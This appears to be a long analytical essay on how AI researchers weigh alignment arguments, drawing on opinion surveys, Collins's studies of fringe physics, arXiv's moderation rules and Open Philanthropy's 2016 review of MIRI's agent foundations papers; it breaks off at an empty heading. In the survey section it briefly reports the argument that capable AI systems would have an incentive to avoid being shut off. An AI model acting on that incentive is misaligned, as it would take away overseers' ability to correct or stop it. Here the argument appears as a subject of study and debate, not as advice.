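The eight safety researchers could also account for much of the correlation by themselves. Their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, against about 3.3 for everyone else. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence near the top of the scale, the whole sample would show a correlation of roughly −0.2, even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone else's opinion. A better test would leave them out and check whether the correlation remains among academics and engineers.

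Field tested whether reading about the subject would change people's minds, as it should if ignorance were the main cause. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and Field could not show that any passage had an effect. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, and people can learn only a little about a subject from five minutes with an excerpt.

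According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Vael Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, including 92 picked at random from those who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% of AI alignment. Gates presented them with the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

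The researchers split on both arguments. Those who rejected the second mostly said that designers would not give a system an objective with that effect, or that people or other AI systems would be watching it. These objections address the argument itself, though many of the people who raised them had only just encountered it. Someone with the right background can engage with an argument in an hour's conversation without having read the literature, but may not know which replies to their objection already exist.

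Five or six months later, 51% of the interviewees said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Gates had no comparison group, and some interviewees may have said yes to be polite to the interviewer. Still, the figure suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the dismissal, at least among researchers willing to spend an hour on the subject.

### What the larger surveys add

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

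This result counts equally against the ideas that ignorance causes dismissal and that sceptics avoid the subject, since both predict that people who have thought less about it will be less worried. It doesn't rule out either idea, because thinking about smarter-than-human machines is different from knowing the alignment literature. Also, many people who are unsure of a small probability will write 5%, which can hide real differences between groups.

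The largest recent survey seems to give a very different picture. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from researchers with papers on arXiv, a website for sharing papers before peer review. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, about 3% of respondents named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came first, at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

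The two surveys can be reconciled. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still name misinformation as their greatest worry because it is already happening. The 3% therefore doesn't measure how many researchers take existential risk seriously, and it doesn't mean that the other 97% have examined the arguments and rejected them.

Each group criticises the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. AI Impacts replies that the newer survey had a response rate of 4%, against 15% for its own. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. At either rate, the people who didn't respond could differ a good deal from those who did.

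O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. They left the term undefined, but people usually mean AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking. About half said yes and a quarter said no. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who said yes and 1% of those who said no, while 10% of those who said no worried most about hype. Similarly, the people in Gates's interviews who accepted the two arguments usually also expected AGI. What researchers expect AI to become may therefore explain both why some of them worry and why they read about alignment, since someone who doesn't expect such systems has little reason to study how they might go wrong.

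AI researchers do not seem to share one attitude, judging by two other surveys published in 2025 and summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues. Bao and colleagues found that 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. In the other survey, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

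Even the newest of these results may be out of date. AI Impacts collected its answers in 2023 and O'Donovan and colleagues in the summer of 2024, before the systems of 2025 and 2026 came out. Both also found their respondents through published papers, so neither would have invited an alignment theorist who writes only on web forums.

The surveys mostly provide a starting assumption for weighing one researcher's verdict. If a machine learning professor dismisses instrumental convergence and nothing else is known about her, she quite likely knows little more than the name, which is easy to check by asking her.

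### The paper that ten physicists would not study

Nobody can read everything, so a researcher who refuses to read an alignment essay may be making a sensible choice. In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, Collins describes how physicists make the same choice.

Towards the end of 2010, a physicist whom Collins calls John Clapham sent him a paper from the journal *Progress in Physics*. LIGO looks for gravitational waves by sending laser light down long tubes with the air pumped out. Clapham argued that this could never work, because a wave would have a measurable effect only if the light travelled through a dielectric, a non-conducting material such as glass. If he was right, an international project costing about a billion dollars could never have succeeded.

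The paper looked professional. Clapham worked in the physics department of an established university, and a physicist in the field told Collins that the text was good and that Clapham knew how to write a scientific paper. Collins emailed it to a dozen gravitational-wave physicists with a questionnaire, asking them to treat the paper as if a colleague had sent it in ordinary correspondence. Ten replied, of whom five were very senior, three were leading theorists, and two were less senior but well established.

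None of the ten had heard of the paper, and none intended to study it further. Two knew the journal as a place for work that could not pass ordinary review. One knew of Clapham as one of a group who think special relativity is wrong. Two said they would ask somebody else's opinion.

Only one respondent, a senior theorist, said he could dismiss the paper at once on purely technical grounds. Years earlier he had calculated how such detectors respond to gravitational waves, and his results disagreed with Clapham's. Collins points out that the calculation used premises Clapham was disputing. Other respondents also objected to the physics, saying that Clapham ignored strong evidence about the speed of light, or that his effect would have shown up in many earlier experiments. But they had not followed his argument to the step where it failed, and saw no need to.

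One respondent had a computer folder of about 800 papers that he expected to be good but had not found time to read. Another said he knew he risked missing an unknown Einstein. They were right about the detectors, since LIGO announced its first detection in 2016.

### Eight clues, applied to alignment

Collins used the replies to list eight things by which specialists judge such a paper. The list is a detailed example of domain-specific discrimination. All eight counted against Clapham, but several work differently when applied to alignment writing.

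| Clue | How it works on alignment writing |
|---|---|
| Training directs a scientist's attention to some literature and away from the rest | Machine learning researchers learn to follow conferences, so they miss forum essays whether good or bad |
| Style, including features that experts can't put into words | Long essays built on thought experiments look odd to people used to methods and results |
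| Never heard of the journal | A forum post has no journal at all |
| Never heard of the author | True of many forum writers, but not of Stuart Russell or Yoshua Bengio, who have also warned about advanced AI |
| Never came across this article or similar ones by the author | Very common, to judge by Field's survey |
| Author has little record of scientific achievement | Useful, provided the judge also counts work in logic or philosophy |
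| The same few authors write for and cite one outlet | Common on alignment forums, as in many small specialties |
| The topic is past its sell-by date | Depends on whether machine learning researchers ever examined it |

Venue, the third clue, can mean little in this field, as the power-seeking theorems show. A researcher who goes by venue would ignore Turner's early web post and respect the NeurIPS paper, although much of the mathematics is the same. Venue was a better clue for physicists, because a good paper on gravitational waves would normally have appeared somewhere they recognised.

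Private vocabulary is a large part of why alignment writing looks strange. A phrase like "coherent extrapolated volition" puts readers off, and an author who doesn't define it leaves them to work out what it means. But every specialty has such terms, and "Markov random field" is no clearer to an outsider. A reader learns more by asking the author to say the same thing in ordinary words. If the result is a clear claim, the term was only shorthand, but if the author can explain it only with more private terms, the reader has better reason to be suspicious.

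Four of Collins's ten respondents objected that Clapham mostly cited himself and papers in the same obscure journals. Another physicist pointed out that Collins cites himself about as often. Collins answered that he had studied the same physicists since 1972 and that people in many other fields now use his work. His answer suggests that readers can tell a small specialty from a closed circle by checking whether anyone outside it has engaged with the work, if only to attack it. The power-seeking theorems do well on this test, since philosophers such as Thorstad and Tarsney have written about them in detail, but much of agent foundations does worse.

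Collins tried the eight clues on himself. After decades among gravitational-wave physicists, he could use only the last one. He had never heard of the journal or the author either, but he didn't know enough physics to tell whether he should have. An experienced physicist from another specialty looked Clapham up online and found no obvious warning signs. If a physicist can miss the clues outside their own specialty, machine learning researchers should not assume they can spot them in decision theory.

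### A run for its money

Collins says that scientists give an idea "a run for its money" when they examine it seriously for a while before rejecting it. The idea is then past its sell-by date, and they may ignore it even though nobody has removed every possible doubt.

Joseph Weber's rejected claims to have seen gravitational waves started the field. Neutrino physicists examined his argument that his detectors would respond far more strongly than accepted theory allowed before rejecting it, but people ignored another unorthodox paper he published in 1996. Physicists have received objections to relativity for a very long time. One senior theorist told Collins that since the mid-1990s he had completely ignored articles making them, which means he had kept reading them for decades after most of his colleagues stopped.

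Outsiders often can't tell that a debate has ended. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, urged members of parliament to read the online literature on the dangers of AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of mothers passing HIV to their babies. They would have found papers on both sides. But mainstream scientists had almost stopped disagreeing about its short-term use in pregnancy, and the remaining critics were publishing in fringe journals.

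The alignment argument about instrumental convergence has been partly examined, through the public dispute of 2019, the power-seeking theorems and Turner's later criticism of those theorems. Anyone who has followed this debate can reasonably say that the simplest version of the argument has been examined and found inadequate. But Field's figures suggest that most machine learning researchers did not follow it. A machine learning researcher who ignores instrumental convergence may therefore be relying on colleagues who have not heard of it, whereas a physicist who ignores anti-relativity papers relies on colleagues who have examined the arguments.

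Other ideas have had much less attention from machine learning researchers. Coherent extrapolated volition dates from 2004, and it was still the least familiar of Field's eight terms. A critic may answer that twenty years without a clear success is long enough to judge an idea, however much attention it received. That is a fair reason for a funder to ask what the work has produced, but a weaker reason to call the idea refuted.

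### Fringe science and marshy ground

In *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (2017), the sociologists Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo looked for signs of fringe science that an official who couldn't follow the physics could use. Bartlett interviewed 17 people active in fringe physics and attended three of their conferences. Many were retired, and a surprising number were electrical engineers.

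The signs concern what people are trying to do, not whether they are right:

- They address the public instead of other scientists, as astrologers do.
- They break the norms of science, as researchers did who took tobacco money to manufacture doubt.
- They want to change what counts as evidence, as creationists do.
- Their main purpose is to oppose an accepted theory, usually relativity.
- They prize individual brilliance and see no need to win over a community.
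- They keep working on a topic that the mainstream debated and then left behind, as parapsychologists do.

Most alignment theory doesn't fit this description well. Some of its authors write popular books and some scorn the machine learning mainstream, but most address other researchers, borrow from established mathematics and argue over each other's posts in public. The sixth sign applies only if the mainstream once had the debate.

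A closer match is what the sociologists call marshy ground, the area between respectable science and the fringe. For long periods, physicists did not consider the foundations of quantum theory a proper subject. They were expected to calculate and ignore the strange interpretations, and journals wrongly rejected work by David Bohm and others. The historian David Kaiser has argued that research from this quasi-fringe later proved valuable to quantum computing and cryptography. The subject also attracted people who wanted quantum theory to explain telepathy, so physicists who stayed away avoided a lot of nonsense but also missed important work.

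### How much the warning signs are worth

Skipping a paper can be sensible even when the reasons for skipping it are weak. Suppose a researcher comes across 1,000 papers from unfamiliar sources, and 2% of them are worthwhile. Warning signs, such as an unknown outlet and a small circle of citations, appear in 90% of the worthless papers and 30% of the worthwhile ones.

| | Worthwhile | Worthless | Total | Chance that a paper is worthwhile |
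|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 6 | 882 | 888 | 0.7% |
| No warning signs | 14 | 98 | 112 | 12.5% |
| All papers | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

A paper with the signs has a 6 in 888 chance of being worthwhile, or about 0.7%. The researcher would have to read 148 such papers, on average, to find a worthwhile one. At three hours each, that would take more than 440 hours, and a researcher with 800 promising papers waiting could use that time better. Among the papers without the signs, one in eight is worthwhile. The researcher should read those and accept that the rule excludes 6 of the 20 worthwhile papers.

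Nearly all of the researcher's confidence that a paper was worthless came from the assumption that 98% of unfamiliar papers are. That assumption alone puts the odds that a paper is worthless at 49 to 1. The signs tripled those odds to 147 to 1, because they are three times as common in worthless papers as in worthwhile ones.

A listener who doesn't share that assumption should take only the threefold change in the odds from the verdict. Suppose a funder has read a proposal, talked to its author and thinks the chance that it is worthwhile is one half. Learning that it has the warning signs should lower this to one quarter, which is still far above 0.7%. If the funder has already noticed the signs, a critic who saw nothing else adds no new information, and neither do ten critics who all reacted to the same unknown journal.

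With alignment writing, the signs may change the odds that an essay is worthwhile by less than a factor of three. Suppose they come mainly from the habit of publishing on forums, and appear in 85% of worthwhile essays and 90% of worthless ones. An essay with the signs then has a 1.9% chance of being worthwhile instead of 2%, so the signs are almost useless. Nobody has measured the true figures. They could be worse than in this example, since anyone can post on forums and the share of worthwhile essays may be well below 2%.

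How closely a judge should read also depends on the stakes. A funder who turns down a good programme may set it back by years, while a researcher usually loses only a little by skipping a good essay. The funder can afford to pay someone to spend a week on a paper that the researcher was right to ignore.

Saying "I'm not going to read this" therefore needs much less support than saying "this is wrong". Collins's respondents mostly said only the first. He thinks their judgement was enough to support the policy decision that LIGO should carry on, though it did not settle whether Clapham's physics was correct. Passing on a decision not to read a paper as if it were a finding about the paper misleads others.

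Collins's questionnaire is a good way to find out whether critics have engaged with the work, and a funder could send them much the same questions. Had you heard of this work before? Have you read it, and for how long? Do you have a technical reason to think it is flawed, and what is it? Whom would you ask for a second opinion? Critics who have engaged with the work can answer the third question by naming a step they think is flawed. Those who haven't can still give a useful reply, because if they admit they only glanced at the work, the funder knows to treat their verdict as a report of warning signs.

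### arXiv's filter

arXiv applies similar clues to thousands of papers a month. Paul Ginsparg founded it in 1991 so that professional physicists could send each other papers without waiting for journals, and it later spread to other subjects, including computer science. Volunteer moderators look at each submission, but they don't referee it. They have to decide quickly what the professionals will want to see.

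In an earlier version of their study, *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (2016), Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo describe how the filter grew. In 1996 arXiv created a "general physics" category for papers by professional physicists that the specialists did not want in their own sections. It was receiving about 30 papers a month, while the specialist sections were receiving 3,500. Physicists know the label is a bad sign, but the site doesn't explain this to anyone else. Clapham's 40 most recent papers were all in this category.

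In the same decade, moderators began to ask whether a competent journal editor would send a paper to a referee. From 2004, new authors needed the support of established ones, unless they qualified through their institution or earlier papers. Ginsparg described the community as "the people we know and respect and the people they refer to us". The sociologists conclude that the criteria are "essentially social", because they are ways of finding out whether an author belongs to the community.

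Such a filter makes mistakes, and authors can find it hard to learn why it rejected their papers. Nicolas Gisin, a physicist at the University of Geneva, complained that moderators had blacklisted two of his graduate students (Physics Today, 2016). The moderators had refused a controversial paper by the students and then a less controversial one, and would not tell him why. Gisin thought they had refused the second paper because of the first.

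Language models have since made it easy to produce something that looks like a paper, and arXiv has tightened its rules. In 2025 it announced that computer science review articles and position papers, which argue for an opinion, must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will post them. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv said it was enforcing an existing policy more strictly. It had never officially accepted such articles, but moderators used to let some through if they were interesting and came from a known researcher. Authors now have to send proof of acceptance, The Decoder noted.

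arXiv made two more changes in 2026. According to Library Learning Space (2026), first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field since January, whereas an email address from a reputable institution used to be enough. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked language model output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension.

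These rules don't single out alignment, but they affect some kinds of alignment work more than others. A theorem or an experiment can be submitted as an ordinary research paper. A conceptual argument about advanced AI, or a case for a research programme, looks much more like a position paper, which has to be accepted by a conference or journal first. An independent theorist may also struggle to find an endorser. The rules probably keep out many bad papers, and the volunteer moderators need some way to limit their workload. But when an alignment argument appears only on a forum, a reader can't tell from its absence on arXiv whether a moderator rejected it, its author couldn't find an endorser, or the author never tried to submit it.

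## A review in which outsiders read the work: MIRI in 2016

Machine learning researchers who dismiss agent foundations have often not read the papers, which makes their verdicts hard to use. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project run by staff from the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, was deciding how much money to give MIRI. It found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate, so it asked a group of computer scientists and machine learning researchers to read some of the agent foundations papers. It later published its reasoning and many of the reviews, and MIRI published a reply.

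MIRI began in 2000 under another name and spent its early years publicising the risks of advanced AI. It switched to full-time technical research in 2013. Its work often didn't fit into any academic subfield, so Open Philanthropy could find few people who clearly had the background to judge it.

### What agent foundations tries to do

Researchers in agent foundations are trying to fill gaps in existing theories of ideal reasoning and decision-making. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Such a reasoner would never be unsure of a distant digit of π, because the digit follows from the definition of π. Real reasoners, human or machine, are often unsure of such things, and MIRI calls this logical uncertainty.

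Another gap concerns systems that reason about their own reasoning, for example when they design a successor. Gödel proved that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so a system that relies on proofs has trouble justifying trust in a copy of itself. MIRI also worked on decision theory for agents that others can copy or predict.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, often struggled to get a clear statement of why filling these gaps would make AI safer. The version he found most convincing assumes that advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and that people may be unable to correct some systems once they are capable enough. Developers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes when they design one, and even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. Researchers should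 therefore understand reasoning in depth first. This argument for basic science is hard to test by looking at one paper, because it does not connect any particular theorem with any particular accident.

### The five results

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another new researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that one of its advisors, Paul Christiano, might have helped to write.

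Paper 1, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is about self-trust. For example, an operating system might be allowed to replace its own code but never to overwrite a certain file. Before it installs a new version, it needs a proof that the new version is safe, and the new version will need the same for its successor. Fallenstein and Kumar worked in HOL, a logic that proof-checking programs use. They built a tower of levels in which a system at one level can trust proofs made at the level below. A taller tower requires a stronger assumption about the existence of very large infinite sets.

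The other four results were about logical uncertainty. Paper 2 was an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on what it means to approximate an answer well when computing it exactly would take too long. Papers 3 and 4, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, each dealt with one part of good reasoning about mathematics. If nobody has computed a certain digit of π, a reasoner using the method in Paper 3 respects the logical relations between claims, so it will not end up giving 60% probability to both "the digit is 7" and "the digit is 3". A reasoner using the method in Paper 4 learns from finished computations, so after seeing many digits it should give 7 and 3 the same probability.

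The simplest ways of getting these two abilities were incompatible. Garrabrant and colleagues combined them in the fifth result, logical induction, which they describe as a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The prices must therefore eventually reflect any pattern that such a trader could spot, because otherwise the trader could use it to profit without limit.

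MIRI thought logical induction was its most impressive result, but the outside reviewers never saw it. MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after an in-person presentation.

### Who judged what

Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. All four did machine learning research and had recently written a paper together on safety problems in the field. Two of them read each of Papers 1 to 4. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. It found only one outside reviewer for Paper 1, because so few people had the right background.

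The outside reviewers had to say whether the arguments were sound, whether the results were new, how hard they would be to obtain, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning with limited time for deduction. Open Philanthropy left the question of AI risk to its advisors, so a professor of online learning could judge a theorem about online learning without also judging a research programme.

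Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and talked to MIRI's staff many times. Finally, he and two colleagues, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, met the advisors for a day to compare impressions.

### The verdicts

Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Paper 1 was the clear exception, and opinions of Paper 2 varied widely. The advisors compared all the submitted work together to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would do much more in that time. The comparison covers only the submitted results, not everything MIRI did in those 18 months.

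The advisors generally did not think that solving the problems in the agenda was crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to find. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale, within 20 years. An advisor could agree with this and still favour the research if they thought such AI was 50 years away or would come from some other method.

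Open Philanthropy was less sure about relevance than about progress. It called its conclusion on relevance particularly tentative and said it was not confident that it fully understood the research.

### Inside the published reviews

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers Papers 1, 3 and 4. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied individually to many of the reviewers' points. Most of the criticism is about the papers' content, and in several places a reader can tell who was right.

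The outside reviewer of Paper 1 estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on a real self-updating program, and Soares agreed.

Estimates for Paper 4 were much lower. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and then a month or two to write a correct proof, because the existing one had gaps. In one step, Garrabrant and colleagues took a bound that holds for any fixed number and applied it to a number that depends on chance. Suppose a theorem gives a small probability that a random score S will reach M, for any fixed M. If M is replaced with S itself, the event becomes "S is at least S", which always happens, so the bound is false.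 The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and said that his co-author Jessica Taylor had posted clarifications. Only someone who had worked through the proof could have made this criticism.

The same reviewer asked why the paper did not use a standard method that follows many predictors at once and gives the most weight to those with the best records. Soares replied that the method fails on an example in the paper, where the outcomes come in longer and longer runs and a fair coin toss determines whether each run is all 1s or all 0s. The right forecast before each toss is 50%. But after a very long run of 1s, the predictor that always predicts 1 has the best record, so the standard method becomes almost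 certain of another 1. The reviewer seems to have missed this point, but had also complained that the paper was hard to follow, and Soares admitted that its notation was more unusual than necessary.

Other disagreements were about what the research was for. Reviewers objected that the algorithm in Paper 3 would take absurdly long to run. Soares answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. Existing theories of ideal reasoning describe procedures that no computer could carry out, so he saw even an extremely slow algorithm as progress.

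One advisor gave double Q-learning as an example of better research. Q-learning, a popular way of training systems with rewards, tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Double Q-learning corrects this, and it improved the performance of real systems. Soares agreed that such work was valuable but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI. He thought the underlying disagreement was about two questions, neither of which a closer reading of Paper 3 would settle: how hard it would be to align very capable systems without a principled understanding of their reasoning, and whether basic research could change what kind of AI people build first.

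An outside reviewer of Paper 3 made the most dismissive and least useful remark in the reviews, that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer was generalising from two or three other MIRI papers, admitted not having read them carefully, and advised taking part of the comment with "a huge grain of salt". The reviewer also gave five specific reasons for doubting that Paper 3's approach would help anyone who has to make decisions with limited computing time. Those reasons are the valuable part of the review and deserve weight.

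Both advisors who reviewed Paper 1 said they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit. The advisor whose review of Paper 3 appears in the collection thought it very possible that he had misjudged the result. The advisors' doubts about relevance were better founded, since they knew how people were building AI systems at the time.

### MIRI's prediction

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the reviews. For each paper, Soares gave probabilities that an outside reviewer would call it bad, "meh" or good, and warned that he had not thought very hard about the numbers.

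| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-trust in HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | Outside reviewer impressed |
| 2. Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| 3. Logical relations between claims | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer impressed |
| 4. Learning from finished computations | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both outside reviewers critical |

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is right, the unenthusiastic reviews are weak evidence about MIRI's progress.

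A negative verdict is weaker evidence if reviewers are often unimpressed by good work. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made substantial progress, and a 95% chance that reviewers will be unimpressed if it has not. If there is also an 80% chance that they will be unimpressed when it has, a negative verdict lowers the funder's estimate of progress only to 46%, since 0.80/(0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 0.46. If reviewers usually recognise progress and that chance is only 40%, the same verdict lowers the estimate to 30%.

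The prediction matters a lot if it is true, but the reviewers' poor opinion of the work does not confirm it, because a group whose work was poor could make the same prediction and see it come true. Soares made his prediction before the reviews, which counts in MIRI's favour because he could not have invented it to explain them away.

Some of his forecasts were also specific enough to be proven wrong. He correctly expected complaints that Paper 4 ignored obvious simplifications from online learning. But he said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one of them found real gaps in a proof. He was too pessimistic about Paper 1. One expert in the relevant niche saw its merit from the paper alone, without long conversations with MIRI. This is some evidence that outsiders can recognise good work of this kind if they have the right background.

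Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, gave a different reason for discounting the reviewers' impressions. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, and thought a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would assume anyone could have come up with them. He saw a difficult proof as often a sign that researchers are still confused. He may be right that difficulty is a poor measure of value, and mathematicians do admire simple ideas. But if neither difficulty nor reviewers' opinions count, a funder needs some other sign of progress. Soares suggested that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as it solved, or failed to solve, more problems.

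### Christiano's opinion and the 2016 grant

Christiano had thought about these topics longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply and have a better sense of how the research could help.

Other explanations are possible. People who think a subject is hopeless rarely spend years on it, so those who know it best will tend to like it even if it has little value. Christiano had also written papers with MIRI researchers. But he had moved from MIRI's approach towards one based on machine learning, so he also knew the reasons for leaving it. Four advisors are too few to tell these explanations apart, but his opinion was a good reason for the funder to be less confident in the other three opinions.

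Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but decided against this because of reservations about the research. It thought there was a case for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year.

Open Philanthropy made the grant partly in case the reviewers were wrong, since other funders were unlikely to support work like this. It also wanted more technical people to think about AI risk, credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, and felt it owed MIRI's staff something for the time they had spent on the review. The grant is therefore poor evidence that the reviewers liked the papers more than they said.

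MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" but found most of the criticisms reasonable. It argued that Papers 3 and 4 were worth more than reviewers had thought because they had led directly to logical induction. Soares accepted that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own.

### Whether the coolness was technical or social

Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. The reviewers might have shared that reaction. In 2017, Dewey pointed out that the kind of work under review had won fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising. He thought social dynamics and poor communication explained some of this, but he had three reasons for thinking they did not explain all of it.

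Dewey's first reason was that the reviewers generally described the papers thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately. Someone reacting to MIRI's reputation would probably have been more careless. Soares's replies mostly support Dewey. He called one of the negative reviews of Paper 4 "quite good" and agreed with nearly all of it. But Soares also corrected the advisors several times about why MIRI cared about a problem. The papers said little about AI safety, and one advisor complained that he would have to guess at the connection. So the reviewers seem to have understood the mathematics better than the reasons for doing it, and the verdict on relevance depends on those reasons.

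Dewey also noted that some reviewers praised some of the work, especially Paper 1. Their praise is good evidence against blanket hostility to MIRI. It is weaker evidence that reviewers didn't judge the other papers more harshly for their unfamiliar style, because Paper 1 had appeared at an established theorem-proving conference and looked much more like ordinary research in its field.

AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing on how to specify human values and on corrigibility, which means building systems that accept correction. Stuart Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work. MIRI's name had not deterred these researchers, but their topics are also easier to study with the usual methods of AI research. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference in uptake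 comes from the merit of the topics and how much from their fit with those methods.

Dewey was only moderately confident about the outside reviewers, whom he barely knew. He was much more confident that the four advisors' opinions came from technical knowledge and research taste, because he had discussed the work with them at length.

He also gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was pretty sure that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, mainly because a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it thought so. Yet far fewer professional philosophers advocated it than he would have expected, which he blamed on social dynamics and communication. Machine learning researchers might likewise be overlooking good work by MIRI.

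Dewey did not think so, because he knew of no comparable group of machine learning researchers who had studied agent foundations closely and come away impressed. This is a sensible distinction, but it makes his conclusion depend heavily on a few people. A handful of philosophers had changed his mind about decision theory, so a few enthusiastic machine learning researchers would probably have had a similar effect.

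### Dewey's credences and Soares's answer

Dewey put rough probabilities on his conclusions, some of them with question marks.

| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations will be applicable to advanced AI systems | 25% |
| Mature work in agent foundations would significantly help people build aligned systems, if there were little other alignment research | About 20% |
| It would still be very helpful alongside other alignment research | About 10% |

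Much of his doubt came from his own technical reasoning rather than from the reviewers. He had found no case where anyone used a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner to fix or explain a problem in a real AI system. The best-known description of this kind is AIXI, which defines an ideal agent that no computer could run. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

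The drop from 20% to 10% reflects his view, held with about 75% credence, that other research looked more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that worked, agent foundations would have little left to add.

Even at a 10% chance, he wanted some of the work to continue, because hardly anyone else would fund it or do it. He thought MIRI was about the right size for this. He also gave weight to MIRI's own opinion. Its researchers were thoughtful and had a good record on AI risk, so he thought it would be a mistake to give them only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than he was.

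Soares replied that Dewey had summarised the basic case decently, but he changed the step about minor mistakes. He was worried about choices that look small early in a design and later make the system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. He thought an AI design with a serious flaw would most likely not work at all, rather than cause a disaster.

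He also rejected the idea that each research problem should prevent a particular kind of failure. Probability theory helps engineers understand many different systems, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help in the same general way. He said AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used.

His examples of useful theory, such as the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon, are all successes, and plenty of elegant theories never proved useful in engineering. But Dewey admitted that his own search for past cases was limited too, because few people may have seriously tried to apply such theories to real systems.

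Soares had already taken some of the blame for the slow progress of Dewey's 100 hours. Midway through the 2016 review, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, and Soares discovered that many ideas he thought he had explained had come across very differently. He said he should have asked Dewey to repeat things back much earlier. Studying work at length with the people who do it therefore doesn't guarantee understanding, especially if they explain it badly.

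A reader of Dewey's assessment also objected that all four advisors had a machine learning background or favoured approaches based on machine learning, so they might share a blind spot. Someone else replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano. The first reader then listed several participants in MIRI's online research forum, who would have understood the work well. But some of them soon joined MIRI's staff, and a funder could hardly have treated them as independent.

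### The 2017 grant

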